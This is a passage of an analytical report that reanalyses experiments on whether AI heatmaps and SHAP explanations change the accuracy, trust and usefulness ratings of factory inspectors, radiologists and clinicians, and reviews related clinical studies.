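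About 14% of the images in both experiments showed a defect or lesion, a far higher share than people would see at work. According to the paper's background section, lung nodules appear in roughly one in 500 chest X-rays. The researchers reply that both groups saw the same images. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that the gain would be the same size in ordinary work. An inspector who sees one defect a day may pay less attention to everything, including the heatmap, or may rely on the heatmap more.

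The experts had no group without AI because the researchers wanted to keep the two AI groups as large as possible. It is therefore unclear whether the score alone helped or distracted the Siemens workers and the radiologists. It probably helped, since the non-experts did much better with it and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported positive outcomes. But 88.6% is only a baseline for measuring what the heatmap added, and might be close to what Siemens workers achieve unaided.

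A group that knew the AI's track record would also have been informative. Nobody had told the workers that the AI's score was right on 195 of 200 boards, and most of their mistakes came from overruling it. Knowing this might have led them to overrule it less, in which case a sentence in the instructions could have produced part of the gain without any heatmap.

Siemens also funded one of the researchers, Torbjørn Netland. The paper declares no competing interests and says the funders had no control over the research.

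### Is a heatmap an explanation or a pointer?

The heatmap did not improve the AI's predictions, but it gave the worker much more information than the score did. A score of 40 means something is probably wrong somewhere on a board with dozens of components, while a red patch on one corner narrows the search to that area. The heatmap group could have done better because they knew where to look, whether or not they understood anything about the AI.

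Psychologists have studied such pointers for about thirty years, in mammography, luggage screening and military surveillance. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) summarize the findings in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Accurate pointers help people a lot, but inaccurate ones do a lot of harm because people stop searching once they have checked the marked spot. They think pointers affect the viewer's mind in much the same way when an AI produces them.

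The factory experiments used a simulated chocolate factory. In the second one, 30 people from a university's volunteer pool looked for a cracked bar in images of moulds holding 81 bars. Before each image, they read a message stating whether an AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves, without a real AI.

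When the box was on the crack, people made errors on 1.9% of images, compared with 32.7% when they saw only the message. When the message was right but the box was on an intact bar, the box raised the error rate from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that people made more errors with a misplaced box because they searched less. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real crack in 54% of images instead of 75%.

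The boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% across all images, including those with misplaced boxes. There was no model for the boxes to explain, yet they produced a gain much like the one at Siemens. This is the best evidence for the pointer interpretation. It also suggests that the Siemens heatmaps were mostly in the right place, although Senoner and colleagues do not report how often the coloured area covered the defect.

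The Siemens heatmap arguably both pointed to the defect and accurately explained the AI's score. The AI gave a board a low score because parts of it did not look like a defect-free board, and the heatmap coloured those parts.

The reply is weaker for the X-rays, where Grad-CAM had to summarize a network with 121 layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that a Grad-CAM heatmap depends largely on what the model has learned, and much less on the image. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) reports a chest X-ray benchmark in which Grad-CAM located disease better than the other methods tested, but all seven did quite poorly compared with human experts. Senoner's team compared their X-ray heatmaps with two other methods and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63, but methods that agree can still all point to the wrong place.

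A third group would have helped to explain why the heatmap was useful. This group could have seen the same score with a plain box around the suspicious area, drawn by an expert or a separate program. If they had done as well as the heatmap group, the benefit would have come from showing the location alone.

The distinction hardly matters to a factory manager choosing inspection software, since the heatmap reduced mistakes either way, but it does matter for other kinds of explanation. A SHAP list for a heart-failure patient does not show the doctor a spot to check against a reference image. If heatmaps help by showing people where to look, the gains at Siemens are little reason to expect similar gains from a SHAP list.

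## How factory workers and radiologists rated the AI

After the inspection task, Senoner and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire with 32 questions in the factory and non-expert experiments and 28 in the radiology experiment. Twelve were the Davis items on usefulness and ease of use. The others covered workload, trust, experience with computers and AI, and how well participants thought they and the AI had performed.

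The researchers describe the questionnaire as exploratory, and none of their preregistered hypotheses concerned the answers. They published the average and standard deviation of the answers to each question, but did not test whether chance could explain the differences between groups. The averages across several questions, the margins of error and the p-values below were calculated for this report from the published figures, using standard formulas.

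### Who answered

The average ratings published for the factory study are consistent with 22 workers who saw only the score and 26 who also saw the heatmap. These are the same workers whose accuracy the researchers analysed, so the ratings exclude the five people in the score-only group who ran out of time. Those five probably felt more rushed and less successful, so excluding them may make the score-only tool look slightly better than it would if they were included.

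The number of radiologists who answered is less clear. Senoner and colleagues write that all of them completed the questionnaire, which would mean 61 without the heatmap and 52 with it. But answers on the scales should be whole numbers, and groups of those sizes could not produce some of the printed averages. For example, the group without the heatmap has a printed average of 5.04 on the productivity item. If its 61 answers add up to 307, the average is 5.03, and if they add up to 308, it is 5.05.

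All the printed averages fit groups of 45 and 44, so about 24 of the 113 radiologists probably did not answer, two thirds of them from the score-only group. This would matter if people who disliked the tool were more likely to skip the questions. The radiology calculations below assume these smaller groups. Using the full groups of 61 and 52 would narrow the margins of error a little and change none of the conclusions.

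The non-experts numbered 151 and 137. They had no inspection job, so the researchers asked them to imagine working in a factory with a similar task. Their answers about "my job" refer to this imagined job, whose task they had practised for half an hour. The Siemens workers answered in German, which is another reason to compare ratings between groups within an experiment and be careful about comparing them across experiments.

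### Usefulness and ease of use

Heatmaps made almost no difference to how useful the Siemens workers thought the AI would be in their jobs. Radiologists and non-experts rated the tool slightly higher with heatmaps. The table shows averages over the six items on each topic, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Difference | Margin of error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: factory | 5.05 | 5.08 | +0.03 | ±0.80 |
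| Usefulness: radiology | 5.00 | 5.21 | +0.21 | ±0.53 |
| Usefulness: non-experts | 5.70 | 5.97 | +0.27 | ±0.25 |
| Ease of use: factory | 4.87 | 5.15 | +0.27 | ±0.65 |
| Ease of use: radiology | 5.20 | 5.40 | +0.20 | ±0.45 |
| Ease of use: non-experts | 5.63 | 5.87 | +0.24 | ±0.24 |

The margins are upper limits, and the true margins are probably somewhat smaller. The supplement gives the spread of each item but not of people's six-item averages, so the margins are calculated as if answers to the six items were perfectly correlated.

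To see where such a margin comes from, take the item "I would find the Artificial Intelligence System useful in my job". The 22 factory workers without heatmaps averaged 5.27, with a standard deviation of 1.42. The 26 with heatmaps averaged 5.23, with a standard deviation of 1.24. The standard error of the difference, which is how much it would typically vary between repeats of the experiment with similar workers, is

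√(1.42²/22 + 1.24²/26) = √(0.092 + 0.059) = 0.39

Multiplying this standard error by 2.02, the value for a 95% interval with groups this small, gives a margin of 0.78 points. The observed difference of −0.04 is therefore compatible with effects from a fall of 0.82 to a rise of 0.74, which would be more than half a standard deviation and a moderate benefit by the usual rule of thumb. If heatmaps did raise this rating by 0.4 points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect less than one time in five.

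So the factory result makes a very large benefit from heatmaps unlikely, but it shows little else and is not evidence that they leave perceived usefulness unchanged. Combining the two expert experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gain of 0.15 points with a margin of up to ±0.44. This is consistent with no effect or with a gain of more than half a point.

Only the non-experts' gain in usefulness is clearly distinguishable from zero, but it is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their ease-of-use gain is borderline under the widest possible margin of error, and would probably be distinguishable from zero under the true margin. The factory and radiology results don't rule out gains of the same size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the non-experts' usefulness gain among people whose answers vary as much as the Siemens workers' did, a study might need up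 to 400 workers in each group, whereas the whole shift had 56.

In the two expert experiments, usefulness ratings also varied less in the heatmap groups, with a smaller standard deviation on 11 of the 12 comparisons. When radiologists rated whether the AI would make their job easier, the standard deviation was 1.45 without heatmaps and 1.08 with them. Perhaps heatmaps reduced the number of people who found the tool useless. But each participant answered all six items, so this is much weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be.

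If the factory result reflects a real lack of effect, the wording of the items may partly explain it. Workers rated whether the AI would make them faster and more productive, and heatmaps did not measurably speed up the work. They also rated the AI's usefulness for their whole job, and the Siemens group included quality engineers and team leaders, who presumably do much besides inspecting boards. A heatmap could prevent ten mistakes in half an hour without changing how much they expected the tool to help over a working week.

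The individual items are too imprecise to test this well, since each has a margin of about 0.8 points. The largest rise in the factory, 0.32 points, was on whether the AI would improve job performance, which fits the idea that workers noticed better work but no extra speed. However, the rating for effectiveness on the job, which means nearly the same thing, fell by 0.17.

The ease-of-use ratings are a little more consistent. All six were higher with heatmaps in each of the three experiments, even though a heatmap adds something to the screen that staff must learn to read. Among radiologists, the clearest difference was in whether the system would be easy to use overall, which they rated 5.16 on average without heatmaps and 5.66 with them (p = 0.02).

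### How well people thought the AI had performed

Siemens workers with heatmaps rated the AI's performance higher than workers who saw only the score. Both groups rated how well the AI had done compared with their expectations, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). Workers with heatmaps averaged 6.08 and workers with only the score averaged 5.00, a difference of 1.08 ± 0.80 points (p = 0.01).

The AI's verdicts were the same in both groups, so these ratings reflect how good the verdicts seemed. A worker who sees a score of 40 and finds nothing wrong with the board may assume the AI raised a false alarm. If the AI also showed a red patch over an empty socket, the same worker would find the missing component and credit the AI.

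Workers with heatmaps also rated their own success higher, averaging 5.81 compared with 5.27 for workers without heatmaps. The difference of 0.54 points has a margin of ±0.53, so the interval only just excludes zero (p = 0.05). Here, people's impressions matched their performance, since workers with heatmaps had made far fewer mistakes.

The radiologists' impressions did not change in the same way, although their accuracy also rose.

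| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's performance against expectations | 5.00 | 6.08 | 4.49 | 4.48 |
| Own success | 5.27 | 5.81 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| Likelihood of a bad estimate by the AI | 3.55 | 3.04 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Finding a clear difference in one experiment but not in the other does not by itself show that the experiments differ. Moderate changes in the radiologists' ratings could have gone undetected, because the margins are about ±0.6 for the AI's performance and ±0.4 for their own success. In a direct comparison, heatmaps raised ratings of the AI's performance by 1.09 points more among factory workers than among radiologists, with a margin of about ±1.0 (p = 0.03). For people's ratings of their own success, the difference was 0.61 points (p = 0.07). The effect of heatmaps probably differs between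 the two experiments for ratings of the AI, but it is uncertain whether it does for people's ratings of themselves.

Radiologists may have found the improvement harder to notice. Nothing in the published procedures suggests that participants learned which of their answers were right, so they had to judge from the images. Radiologists had no reference image to settle doubtful cases. Their gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, and a radiologist who correctly dismisses a faint shadow as harmless gets no sign of having avoided a mistake.

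The AI's accuracy may have mattered too, since the radiology AI was wrong four times as often as the factory AI. Heatmaps can help users see that an AI is accurate, but this would have benefited the radiology AI less. Its heatmaps may also have exposed weaknesses, such as a coloured area where the radiologist saw nothing of interest, which would offset any favourable impression. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these possibilities.

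The non-experts' ratings fall in between. Their rating of the AI against expectations rose from 5.72 to 6.15 (p < 0.001), while their rating of their own success rose from 5.68 to 5.87, a difference that could be due to chance. They had used the same boards and reference images as the Siemens workers, so their answers support the finding that heatmaps made this AI seem better. Their answers give less support to the idea that people noticed how much their own performance had improved.

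Comparisons between occupations also show that people's sense of success is only loosely tied to their results. Among people who saw only the score, Siemens workers got about 1 board in 15 wrong and rated their success at 5.27, while radiologists disagreed with the correct labels on more than 1 X-ray in 4 and rated theirs at 5.64. People presumably judge themselves against how hard the task feels and how well they think a colleague would do. A manager who used these ratings to decide which department needed help would pick the factory workers, who made fewer errors.

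### Trust, workload and the clarity of explanations

Self-reported trust was slightly higher with heatmaps in all three experiments, but none of the differences is statistically significant. On the statement that they could trust the AI, factory workers averaged 4.86 without heatmaps and 5.04 with them, radiologists 3.87 and 4.07, and non-experts 5.66 and 5.80. The non-experts did become more confident in the AI (5.52 and 5.89) and more inclined to call it reliable (5.63 and 5.93), and both differences are statistically significant.

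People's behaviour changed more clearly than their stated opinions. Radiologists who saw heatmaps accepted about 10 percentage points more of the AI's correct verdicts than those who didn't, but reported almost the same level of trust in it. A hospital that only asked its staff about trust would therefore have missed most of the change. The heatmaps may have helped radiologists decide individual cases without changing their opinion of the system.

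Radiologists also rated the AI's usefulness well above its trustworthiness. Without heatmaps, they gave it 5.00 for being useful in their job and 3.87 for being trustworthy, just below the midpoint of 4. They seem to have been willing to use a tool whose output they would want to check. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people must trust a tool before they find it useful, although radiologists who trusted the AI more could still have found it more useful.

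Some of the non-experts probably chose high numbers whatever the question. They agreed more strongly than the Siemens factory workers that the AI was reliable, but also that it was deceptive (3.79 compared with 3.27 in the score-only groups). They also rated clicking through photographs as more physically demanding (4.09 compared with 3.09). Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this habit should be about equally common with and without heatmaps, so it is unlikely to explain the higher usefulness ratings with heatmaps. It does make the high overall level of the non-experts' ratings hard to trust.

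Heatmaps did not make the work feel easier for the factory workers or the radiologists. The table gives each group's average answers, and a higher number means a greater burden.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.41 | 3.54 | 3.80 | 3.73 |
| Physical demand | 3.09 | 2.85 | 2.18 | 2.52 |
| Feeling rushed | 3.59 | 3.92 | 2.76 | 3.16 |
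| Effort | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.36 |
| Frustration | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.91 |

Chance could easily produce any of these differences. The non-experts' answers on workload hardly differed between the groups either. It is a little surprising that factory workers who made about a fifth as many mistakes reported exactly the same average effort. Perhaps they looked at every board just as carefully but found more of what they were looking for. The study could also have missed a difference in how rushed people felt, because answers are missing from the workers who ran out of time.

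In the factory and non-expert experiments, the researchers also asked whether the AI provided clear explanations for its outputs. Heatmaps raised the average rating from 4.59 to 5.04 among the Siemens workers, which is within the margin of ±0.70, and from 4.99 to 5.71 among the non-experts, which is clearly more than chance. Surprisingly, people without heatmaps, who received only a number between 0 and 100, still leaned on average towards agreeing that the explanations were clear. They may have counted the number as an explanation, since the instructions said what a score below 90 meant, or the reference image may have made the verdicts seem self-explanatory.

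If people who see only a score already feel reasonably well informed, adding a heatmap can raise perceived clarity only modestly, and any effect on perceived usefulness will be smaller still. Hamm and colleagues had the same difficulty with forged signatures, where SHAP colouring barely raised the overall rating of explainability.

Non-experts with heatmaps also said they had relied on the AI more (5.54 compared with 4.96), a difference well beyond chance. The factory workers' answers moved in the same direction, from 4.32 to 4.77, with a margin of ±0.83. The researchers did not ask the radiologists this question, which is unfortunate because in their experiment people with heatmaps followed slightly more of the AI's mistakes.

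### How many of these differences could be chance?

With this many questions, some differences will look convincing by chance. Of the 32 questions in the factory study, 29 were about the task and the AI, and three were about people's background. If heatmaps had no effect on the answers, we would still expect one or two of the 29 to show a difference at p < 0.05. Two did, one about how the AI performed against expectations and the other about the worker's own success. In the radiology study, one of 26 questions did, the rating of overall ease of use.

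The standard correction for testing 29 questions divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 29, which would require a p-value below about 0.002. Both factory p-values are well above that. On the factory data alone, the finding about perceived performance would be only a promising lead.

The non-expert results considerably strengthen the evidence for a difference in how the AI performed against expectations. Non-experts' answers to the same question differed in the same direction, with a p-value of about 0.0001, which remains significant after the correction. The non-expert results don't similarly support the own-success result. About a dozen of the non-experts' 29 answers differed at the 0.05 level, far too many to attribute to chance, though five of those were usefulness items that largely measure one opinion.

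The background questions provide another check, because a half-hour task should not affect the answers much. Radiologists with heatmaps rated their general IT skills at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the others. This difference of 0.30 standard deviations is larger than the one in perceived usefulness, and the heatmaps are very unlikely to have caused it. Factory workers with heatmaps said they were more familiar with AI, by 0.44 standard deviations, though using a heatmap could conceivably have made them feel that way. Differences of this size can evidently occur between random groups even when the tool has no effect.

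### Did the people who did better give higher ratings?

Ratings and accuracy are easier to compare in standard deviations. The figures below for usefulness and ease of use are approximate, and probably slightly too low, because they use the average spread of single items.

| Difference made by the heatmap, in standard deviations | Factory | Radiology | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 1.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
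| Perceived usefulness | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| AI's performance against expectations | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| Own success | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.18 |

The margins of error on the ratings are about ±0.57 in the factory, ±0.42 in radiology and ±0.23 for the non-experts. The experiment with the largest gain in accuracy had the smallest gain in perceived usefulness. Three experiments with such wide margins cannot establish an inverse relationship, but they also provide no evidence that usefulness ratings reflect how much a heatmap helps. Ratings of the AI's performance reflected this better in the two circuit-board experiments, but not in radiology.

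These are all comparisons between groups. A firm might also want to know whether the particular workers who inspect well with a tool are the ones who call it useful, and group averages can't answer that. Imagine six inspectors:

| Inspector | Heatmap | Balanced accuracy | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 84% | 6 |
| B | No | 88% | 5 |
| C | No | 92% | 4 |
| D | Yes | 94% | 7 |
| E | Yes | 96% | 6 |
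| F | Yes | 98% | 5 |

The heatmap group averages 96% accuracy and a rating of 6, compared with 88% and 5 for the others, so ratings and accuracy appear to rise together. Within each group, however, the most accurate inspector gives the lowest rating, perhaps because someone who can spot defects unaided needs the tool less. When all six inspectors are pooled, the correlation between accuracy and rating is exactly zero.

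The reverse can happen too. In the signature experiment, participants who gave higher ratings for clarity also tended to give higher ratings for usefulness, although the groups' average ratings hardly differed.

To find out whether the more accurate workers at Siemens rated the AI higher, one would correlate accuracy with ratings separately within the heatmap and score-only groups. Senoner and colleagues did not publish this analysis, but they offer the individual data on request. The factory data might not settle the question anyway. With 48 people, even a moderate correlation of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from chance, and most workers with heatmaps scored so close to 100% that their accuracy varied little. Data from the 288 non-experts would give a more precise answer, but those participants were only imagining the job.

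### The claim about work experience

Two of the researchers, Senoner and Feuerriegel, drew a broader conclusion in *Augmented intelligence*, an October 2023 article on the World Economic Forum's website. They write that their research shows explainable AI "also improves work experience and job performance". They describe the Siemens experiment and a semiconductor factory project in which process experts used explanations to trace the causes of defects, and quality losses fell by more than half. They give no figures on work experience from either.

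The Siemens workers had filled in their questionnaires two years earlier. Their results support the claim about job performance, at least for this inspection task, but give much less support to the claim about work experience. No question asked whether people enjoyed the work or were satisfied with it. The closest question, about feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed, had the same average rating with and without heatmaps, as did the question about effort. The usefulness ratings were nearly identical.

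In the claim's favour, workers with heatmaps felt more successful and thought better of the AI, and both could reasonably count as part of a good experience at work. But these are the two results that stood out among 29 questions. The paper published a year later in *Scientific Reports* claims only that helping workers succeed at their tasks could contribute to higher satisfaction.

Senoner has a commercial interest in this claim. His guest page on the Augmented podcast's site, *Julian Senoner* (2023), describes him as co-founder and chief executive of EthonAI, which develops an AI platform for detecting and preventing manufacturing defects. The Forum's article also gives his position at the company. His interest does not make the claim wrong, but readers might expect him to make the strongest case he can for explainable AI in manufacturing.

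Senoner and Feuerriegel also argue that workers' reluctance to trust opaque algorithms has held back AI in manufacturing, and that explanations are what has been missing. The workers at Siemens who saw only the AI's score showed little of this reluctance. They tended to find the AI useful, trustworthy and better than expected, and on average disagreed that it was deceptive or would do harm. They may have been unusually open to it because they worked at a technology company and were trying out the tool for half an hour. But people who already think fairly well of a black-box tool have less distrust for an explanation to reduce.

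## Clinical experiments that compare ratings with and without explanations

Each Siemens worker and US radiologist used only one version of the AI, and heatmaps made no clear difference to how useful they expected it to be. In many clinical experiments, the same people try several versions, and some of these experiments have found much larger differences in ratings. The strongest positive result comes from a study of blood products for surgical patients.

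### Blood products before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, September 2025) tested three versions of a decision-support tool on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. The first version gave only the AI's result, the second added a SHAP chart, and the third added both the chart and a written clinical explanation.

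With each version, the clinicians worked through six short patient descriptions. They made a decision, saw the tool's output and decided again. The researchers varied the order of the versions between clinicians, so no version benefited from always coming last.

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
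| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The lower three rows combine the study's separate averages for faculty, fellows and residents. SHAP alone raised usability scores by about 0.5 standard deviations, from well below the usual benchmark of 68 to just above it. The fullest version raised usability scores by about 0.9 standard deviations and trust by about 1.3. For comparison, heatmaps raised the radiologists' usefulness ratings by about 0.17 standard deviations.

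Satisfaction with the explanation rose most, by about two standard deviations, but this is the least informative result because clinicians using the plainest version were rating an explanation they had not received.

The usability scale does not measure perceived usefulness, because none of its ten statements is about whether the tool would improve the clinician's work. Average agreement with the closest statement, "I think I would like to use this system frequently", rose from 2.97 out of 5 to 3.63 with SHAP and 4.08 with both explanations. This statement and the ones on confidence and how well the system's functions fitted together account for more than half of the total rise in usability. Clinicians found all three versions about equally complex and cumbersome, so the extra material on the screen did not seem to bother them.

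The study did not test the written explanation without the SHAP chart, so it cannot show whether clinicians still needed the chart once they had a paragraph in clinical language.

The results also varied with seniority:

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice: faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice: fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
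| Weight of advice: residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability: faculty | 60.7 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Usability: fellows | 67.2 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Usability: residents | 58.8 | 64.4 | 70.4 |

Without an explanation, faculty moved about a third of the way towards the AI's advice. With both explanations they moved nearly three quarters of the way, as far as the residents did. The published averages imply that the sample had only 11 faculty members, along with 9 fellows and 43 residents. The rise among faculty is statistically significant, but chance could easily explain why it was larger than the rise among residents, so the result is not good evidence that senior doctors need explanations more than junior ones do.

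Adding a written explanation to the SHAP chart raised residents' usability ratings by another 6 points but barely changed those of faculty and fellows. Residents may have found the chart harder to interpret without the text, though the groups are too small to be confident of this.

Across the whole study, clinicians who gave higher ratings also tended to accept more of the advice, but in surgical departments ratings rose without a clear rise in acceptance. The 20 or so clinicians there rated usability at 57.9 for the plainest version and 69.1 for the fullest, and their trust rose by more than a standard deviation. Their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate real change, but a hospital that relied on the questionnaires would have expected a much bigger change in what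 surgeons ordered.

### Why accepting more advice is not the same as being right

Suppose a surgeon plans to order four units of red blood cells, sees the AI recommend two and settles on three. The weight of advice is 0.5 regardless of how many units the patient needs. The AI has improved the order if the patient needs two units but made it worse if the patient needs four, in which case a persuasive explanation may have contributed to the mistake.

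The blood-products study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. None of these shows whether the clinicians' final decisions were better for patients.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, offer a way to tell whether accepting an AI's advice was justified. They asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images that had reference ages. They define reliance on the AI as appropriate if participants move towards its estimate when it is closer to the reference age than their own first guess, and don't move towards it when it is further away.

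The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's estimates, and finally with both estimates and explanations. With explanations, the average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of appropriate decisions rose from 66% to 69%, but both changes could be due to chance. The AI's estimates cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. It fell to 14.3 days when explanations were added, but this further drop could also be due to chance.

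### Four levels of explanation for breast ultrasound

More explanation can also coincide with worse decisions. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) recruited 28 US clinicians (17 radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 in other breast cancer care roles). The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, first without AI and then with four versions of an AI tool, with ten images for each.

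The versions came in a fixed order, each with more information than the last. The first gave only a suggested diagnosis. The second added the probability of each diagnosis, and the third also marked where the tumour seemed to be. The fourth distinguished between areas marked with high and low confidence. The AI was 81% accurate in the researchers' own tests.

For each image, clinicians rated how much they agreed with the AI and how much they trusted it. If their agreement was below neutral, they entered their own diagnosis. After each set of ten images, they answered more questions about the tool. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the simplest version.

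| | Diagnosis only | With probabilities | With tumour location | With location and confidence areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.03 | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.89 |
| Perceived accuracy of the AI | 3.04 | 2.71* | 3.00 | 2.79* |
| Ease of understanding the suggestion | 3.18 | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.71* |
| Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy | 73.6% | 74.1% | 66.3%* | 66.8%* |

Clinicians diagnosed more accurately with any of the four versions of the AI than without it, but none of the added explanations clearly improved on the plain suggestion. Clinicians also spent more than 50% longer on each image with the most detailed version. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest version was the best overall.

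The clinicians rated the statement "AI would be useful in my job" only once, before they had seen any of the versions, so the experiment has no usefulness ratings for the separate versions. Trust and perceived accuracy are the nearest substitutes. However, trust had a correlation of 0.85 with agreement, so the trust ratings may largely reflect whether the AI had reached the diagnosis the clinicians would have made themselves.

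Displaying probabilities may have lowered perceived accuracy by showing when the AI was unsure. Someone who reads "benign tumour" may assume the AI is confident, then think less of it on learning that it put the probability at 55%. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports further results, apparently from the same 28 clinicians, that fit this interpretation. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. If the AI is less reliable on such images, this caution is sensible, and the lower ratings are a sign that clinicians understood the information.

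The companion paper also attributes overreliance to high probabilities, but the evidence is weak. Its abstract reports a substantial increase in trust, but the increase in its results is only 0.10 points and could be due to chance. It also reports that diagnostic accuracy fell by a statistically significant 1.5 percentage points with high probabilities and by a non-significant 8.7 points with low ones. The two estimates should be about equally precise, so the figures have probably been swapped. Even if accuracy did fall by 8.7 points with high probabilities, the probabilities may not have been the cause, because every image without a probability came from the simplest version of the tool.

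The fixed order also makes the fall in diagnostic accuracy hard to interpret. Clinicians saw the two most detailed versions last, after judging at least 30 images, and may have been tired by then. If the sets contained different images, the later ones may have been harder, or the AI may have made more mistakes on them. An AI that is right 81% of the time could easily get seven images right in one set of ten and nine in another. The fall was about 7 points, or less than one extra mistake per clinician.

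The companion paper reports that stress was significantly higher with the version that added tumour location than with the simplest version, though mental demand hardly changed. Tiredness could have contributed to the higher stress too. But neither tiredness nor harder images would readily explain why perceived accuracy fell when probabilities were added and then recovered with the next version.

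### Blood samples with the wrong patient's name

*Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (Lancaster Farrell, 2022) found no benefit from explanations in a between-person experiment. Volunteers tried to spot "wrong blood in tube" errors, in which the blood comes from someone other than the patient named on the tube. Laboratory staff can detect these errors when the results look implausible for that patient. Half of the volunteers saw the AI's predictions with explanations, and half saw only the predictions.

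The volunteers reviewed 1,590 sets of results. Volunteers who saw explanations agreed with the AI 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for those who did not (p = 0.46). The two groups were also about equally accurate. The AI was known to be better than laboratory staff at this task, so greater agreement should have improved their performance.

The title refers to trust, but Lancaster Farrell measured it by the rate of agreement rather than by questionnaire. The result therefore shows that explanations did not noticeably change what staff did, but not whether staff would have rated the explained version as more trustworthy or useful. The margin of error on the 1.5-point difference would be about ±3.7 points if every decision were independent, and it should be somewhat wider because each volunteer made many decisions. A gain in agreement as large as the radiologists' 10 points with heatmaps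 is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The study appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, so it cannot show how staff would respond to the fluent written explanations that language models now produce.

### Baseline ratings, type of explanation and wording

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) also found a positive effect in intensive care, where 24 clinicians rated an AI's treatment recommendations 0.83 points more useful, on a scale from 1 to 7, when a SHAP chart accompanied the text. The table compares this with the other experiments on experts and with the signature-forgery experiment.

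| Experiment | Versions each person saw | Explanation | Ratings with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Three, in varied order | SHAP chart, then clinical text as well | Usability and trust clearly higher |
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | Several, in fixed order | SHAP chart | Usefulness clearly higher |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Several, in fixed order | Probabilities and tumour location | Trust similar, perceived accuracy lower in two versions |
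| Nicolson and colleagues | Several, in fixed order | Heatmaps and similar past images | Trust slightly lower, within chance |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | One | Heatmap | Usefulness slightly higher, within chance |
| Hamm and colleagues, signatures | One | SHAP colouring | Usefulness slightly higher, within chance |

The trust figures don't fit the idea that results were mixed because some tools started with low ratings and had more room to improve. Converted to a five-point scale, trust without explanations averaged 3.2 in the blood-products study and 3.0 in the breast-cancer experiment. In the foetal-age study, agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" averaged 3.3. With explanations, trust rose in the blood-products study, stayed about the same in the breast-cancer experiment and, if anything, fell in the foetal-age study. The non-experts who inspected circuit boards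 don't fit the idea either. They gave the AI the highest usefulness ratings without heatmaps and still showed the largest gain.

The type of explanation is a more likely reason for the difference in results. Both clear gains came from SHAP charts built on patients' clinical data, which doctors already use to make decisions. For instance, a chart showing that low haemoglobin strongly influenced a prediction would be easy to understand for someone ordering blood.

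The explanations in the foetal-age study were much less familiar. They marked parts of the ultrasound image and showed parts of past images that the AI rated as similar. None of the clinicians had used heatmaps for image analysis before, and sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as the head. Some clinicians found the explanations helpful, but others were confused by them or saw no connection between the past images and the current one. Average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when explanations were added, a change just short of statistical significance.

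*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied AI for cancer staging, the assessment of how far a cancer has spread. Its interviews showed that trust was strongest when the explanation followed clinical reasoning, and that an abstract format often undermined trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, mentions a study in which trust fell because the explanations marked locations inaccurately.

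Wording can affect ratings even when the underlying explanation stays the same. One clinician Haas and colleagues interviewed admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, and most participants found the chart intuitive once someone had explained it. In the blood-products study, adding clinical text to the SHAP chart raised trust by 2.1 points across eight statements, or about 0.26 points per statement. Truss and colleagues found almost the same gain, 0.25 points, when they added text to charts for online participants, and it was statistically significant in six of their seven scenarios. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the samples and questions differed. Text written for clinicians may give them extra medical reasons to accept the advice, as well as making the chart clearer.

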